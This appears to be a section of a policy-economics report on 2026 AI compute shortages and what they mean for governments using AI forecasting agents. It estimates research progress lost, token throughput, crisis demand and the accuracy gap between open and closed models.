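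Developers have had to make choices like this in 2026. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, quoted by the investor Tunguz (2026), said the company was making "very tough trades" over projects it couldn't pursue for lack of compute. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that OpenAI shut down its video app Sora to free chips for coding and business products. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Elon Musk warned engineers at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, that they could be fired for wasting chips. Because rivals pay billions to rent that capacity, an internal project has to be worth more than the rent SpaceX would give up.

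Anthropic's spending suggests that it puts a high value on chips for research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Yet Axios reported in April that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. If Anthropic wouldn't move more chips from research to paying customers, a team asking for free chips would need a very good case.

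### What 1% of research compute costs in progress

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a developer would lose:

research progress = constant × compute^ε

Here ε is the elasticity of progress with respect to compute. If ε is 0.5, an illustrative value, a company that keeps 99% of its research compute makes √0.99 ≈ 99.5% as much progress, a loss of roughly two days a year. If progress were proportional to compute, ε would be 1 and the loss would be nearly four days.

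The same formula, still with an ε of 0.5, gives the loss for each of the four levels of demand in the previous section, assuming that research gets half of OpenAI's $50 billion:

| Assumed demand | Share of research compute | Progress lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One million forecasts | 0.03% | 1.4 hours |
| 10,000 questions, forecast daily | 0.12% | 5 hours |
| 100,000 questions, 1,024 branches each | 3.3% | 6 days |
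| 10,000 agents at $300 a day | 4.4% | 8 days |

A company would lose nothing by giving up 1% of its compute if the analysis made its remaining research 0.5% more productive, perhaps by helping it avoid a few bad projects. But most policy analysis wouldn't do that, and would mainly benefit governments and the public while delaying the company's research. A company in a close race might therefore refuse a two-day delay even if the public would gladly accept it. Paying the company would help if it could use the money to rent more chips.

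### How much text the world's chips can process

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much text Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, could produce if it ran on every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

The estimate divides each request into two stages. In the first, the chips read many input tokens at once and store intermediate results for each. In the second, they write the output one token at a time. For each new token, they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes, along with the stored results for all the text so far. The time for each stage depends on whichever is slower:

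time = the larger of (time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

Arithmetic usually limits how fast a model reads input, while moving data usually limits how fast it writes output. Requests that run together can share one fetch of the parameters, so a rack of 72 chips produces more text per second as it takes on more requests, up to about 870 with 8,000-token inputs. Epoch AI also allowed for two common techniques: reading one request while writing another, and using a small model to guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks.

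Real chips don't reach their theoretical speeds. Epoch AI therefore fitted the model to 111 speed tests, which implied that chips achieve about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. It then calculated how much text all the chips could produce if each request asked for 1,000 tokens of output:

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
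|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 65 billion |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that most of the fall in output comes from the extra reading. Each token also takes more compute when the input is long, because the model has to relate it to everything before it. A request with 128,000 input tokens takes as much capacity as 40 requests with 8,000 each, although it is only 16 times as long.

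This matters for analysis because an agent doing it reads far more than it writes. It could put the draft export rule, several years of trade data and a dozen reports into one 128,000-token request. Splitting the material into 16 parts, summarising each in 1,000 tokens and then reading the summaries would take less than half the capacity, but a summary could leave out a detail that should have decided the forecast.

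### Supply, demand and a million forecasts a day

Epoch AI expects the world's inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, as companies install more and better chips. Demand is harder to measure, but the number of tokens that Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year, and so has an estimate for all providers by the research group Exponential View. If capacity and demand keep growing at these rates, demand will almost triple each year relative to capacity. Demand that started at a tenth of capacity would catch up in just over two years.

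Epoch AI also calculated that the software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used as much as Meta's employees do, or as much as Apple reportedly allows. The chips could easily deliver that with short inputs, but might not with the longest ones. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents that work with long inputs.

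The conclusion is plausible, but the growth figures are weak evidence for it. A token from a small model that summarises search results takes far less compute than one from a leading model, and nobody outside the companies knows how many tokens come from each. Prices have also fallen, which increases demand. The supply estimate leaves out older chips and other makers' chips, but it also assumes that all the Nvidia chips do inference, when developers use many of them for research.

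Demand for forecasts is tiny by comparison. A million forecasts a day, at 50,000 tokens each, would take:

1,000,000 × 50,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 580,000 tokens per second

Exponential View estimates that providers worldwide process roughly 5 billion tokens a second, so the forecasts would add about 0.01%. One run of Murphy's system costs 12 cents on average, and at that price the forecasts would cost about $42 million a year.

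The world total includes a lot of work by small models, so one leading developer may be a better comparison. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's token use rose from 6 billion to 15 billion a minute between October and March. The March rate is 250 million a second, and the forecasts would add 0.23% to it.

More work per question can change this result. If each of the million daily questions needed 88 forecasts with ten runs each, they would take about 510 million tokens a second, or a tenth of all the tokens providers process worldwide. But few governments have a million new questions a day, and 10,000 a day would take only 0.1% with the same work per question.

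### When analysts could still go short

A ministry that needs one particular model may be unable to get it, even if it would use only a small share of the world's tokens. Tunguz reports that Anthropic limited its newest model to about forty organisations in spring 2026, for reasons of both capacity and security. Even customers with access can run into limits. Nick Patience, an industry analyst, cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude reported that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

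Outages are another problem. Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time, according to The Decoder, against an industry standard of 99.99%. That means 92 hours of downtime a year instead of 53 minutes. Outages hardly affect a routine forecast, but they could be serious if they came when many people needed answers at once.

A small demand is most likely to compete for compute during a crisis. The ministry's revised study of the export rule needed about 14 agents for a week. If China blockaded Taiwan and the minister wanted a study of that size within an hour, it would take about 2,300 agents. At FutureSearch's probable token use and DeepSeek's processing rate, those agents would need between 2,600 and 5,300 chips for that hour. If fifty governments did this at once, they would need 130,000 to 265,000 chips, or 8–16% of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Spread over a year, the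 same fifty studies would take less than 0.002% of that capacity. But chip time can't be stored, so an annual average is a poor guide to whether enough chips will be available on the day.

It may also be impossible to rent so many chips at short notice. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand rentals had sold out for every type of chip, and that customers wouldn't give up the chips they had even as prices rose. Later in the year, SemiAnalysis found that short rentals were still scarce because most of the smaller cloud companies preferred large five-year contracts. A government that expects to need analysis in a crisis would do well to reserve capacity in advance, even though the chips may do less valuable work most of the time.

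If a developer keeps its best model for its own staff, outsiders can't buy forecasts from it. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker sees signs of continued improvement in unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer's own analysts could use an unreleased model, but they would compete directly with its researchers for chips. Baker also expects AI-assisted research to increase the number of experiments, which would make that competition harder.

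### Ways around a shortage

Many forecasts can wait a few hours. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic made usage between 1pm and 7pm GMT count more towards subscribers' limits, to move work to quieter hours. A ministry in Europe could run its daily forecasts overnight. The developer could otherwise use those idle chips for small experiments, but these are likely to be among its least valuable uses of compute. Alderson notes that shifting work has a limited effect when demand grows as fast as Anthropic's.

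Analysts can also afford to pay more per hour than most users, because each forecast uses little chip time. EconoTimes puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, about four times October's rate for an H100. The higher estimate for one of Murphy's forecasts was 11 minutes on an H100. Even if the forecast took as long on the B300, which is much faster, it would cost about $2. A ministry deciding on a rule that affects billions of dollars of trade can easily pay ten times that.

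By the end of 2026, the shortage had eased for some buyers. SemiAnalysis found that rental contracts for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 were 10% cheaper in November than in October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). It was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. Foreign customers had rented about 300 megawatts of the new supply until American export rules changed. In The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some start-ups may have rented too many servers.

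The surplus is in small clusters, which suit analysis. Musk says prices are falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that don't need fast connections, while large, fast clusters are still getting more expensive. Training a big model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, but forecasting agents work mostly independently, so they can run on many small clusters. At DeepSeek's rate, the 10,000 agents in the earlier estimate would need about 3,000 H100-equivalents, which could fit in one of these small clusters.

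This doesn't completely separate the two markets. 凤凰网 also reports that SpaceX wants to rent outside chips to run its Grok models, so it can use all of its remaining capacity at the Colossus 2 data centre for training. A developer willing to put its model on someone else's chips can do the same with analysis. It would then spend money on the analysis but lose hardly any research. But Baker says that companies looking for at least 1,024 chips can't find enough even when they offer more than November's prices, so a big new analysis programme might still have to wait.

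Open-weight models give outsiders the most freedom, because anyone with suitable chips can run them. Mantell and Stewart report that since January 2026 the best ones have been about four months behind the best closed models. There are also many chips outside the leading companies. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. That may change, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the industry's. If their combined share is 20% and grows by 33% a year, it will reach 40% in about two and a half years.

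### How much accuracy a weaker model loses

A ministry that can't get the best model needs to know how much worse its forecasts will be. The cleanest comparison comes from Metaculus, which gave 65 of its own basic bots the same prompt in spring 2026. Each bot's score below is relative to the other bots, so the average bot scores about zero.

| Model | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
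| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
| o3 | 8.46 | 5.18 to 11.74 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, with reasoning | 7.22 | 3.84 to 10.60 |
| GPT-4.1, with an improved prompt | 6.84 | 3.10 to 10.57 |

The open model, DeepSeek 3.2, scored about four points lower than GPT-5.1. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of that size is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability about 4% lower, for example 50% instead of 52%. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the true gap could be close to zero or about twice as large.

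A four-point gap is also consistent with the lag in general ability, since the basic bots would gain 3.6 points in four months at their earlier rate of improvement. The gap is smaller than the gain from a good scaffold in the fall 2025 tournament, so a ministry that uses an open model in a carefully built forecaster could do better than one that gives the best closed model a single simple prompt.

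The loss is probably larger for harder work. The basic bots only had to turn the news they were given into a forecast, but an agent doing a policy study has to choose what to investigate and notice when its reasoning has gone wrong. Mantell and Stewart compare the average gap between open and closed models to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A gap that size could matter much more in a long study, where one bad early decision can ruin the rest of the work.
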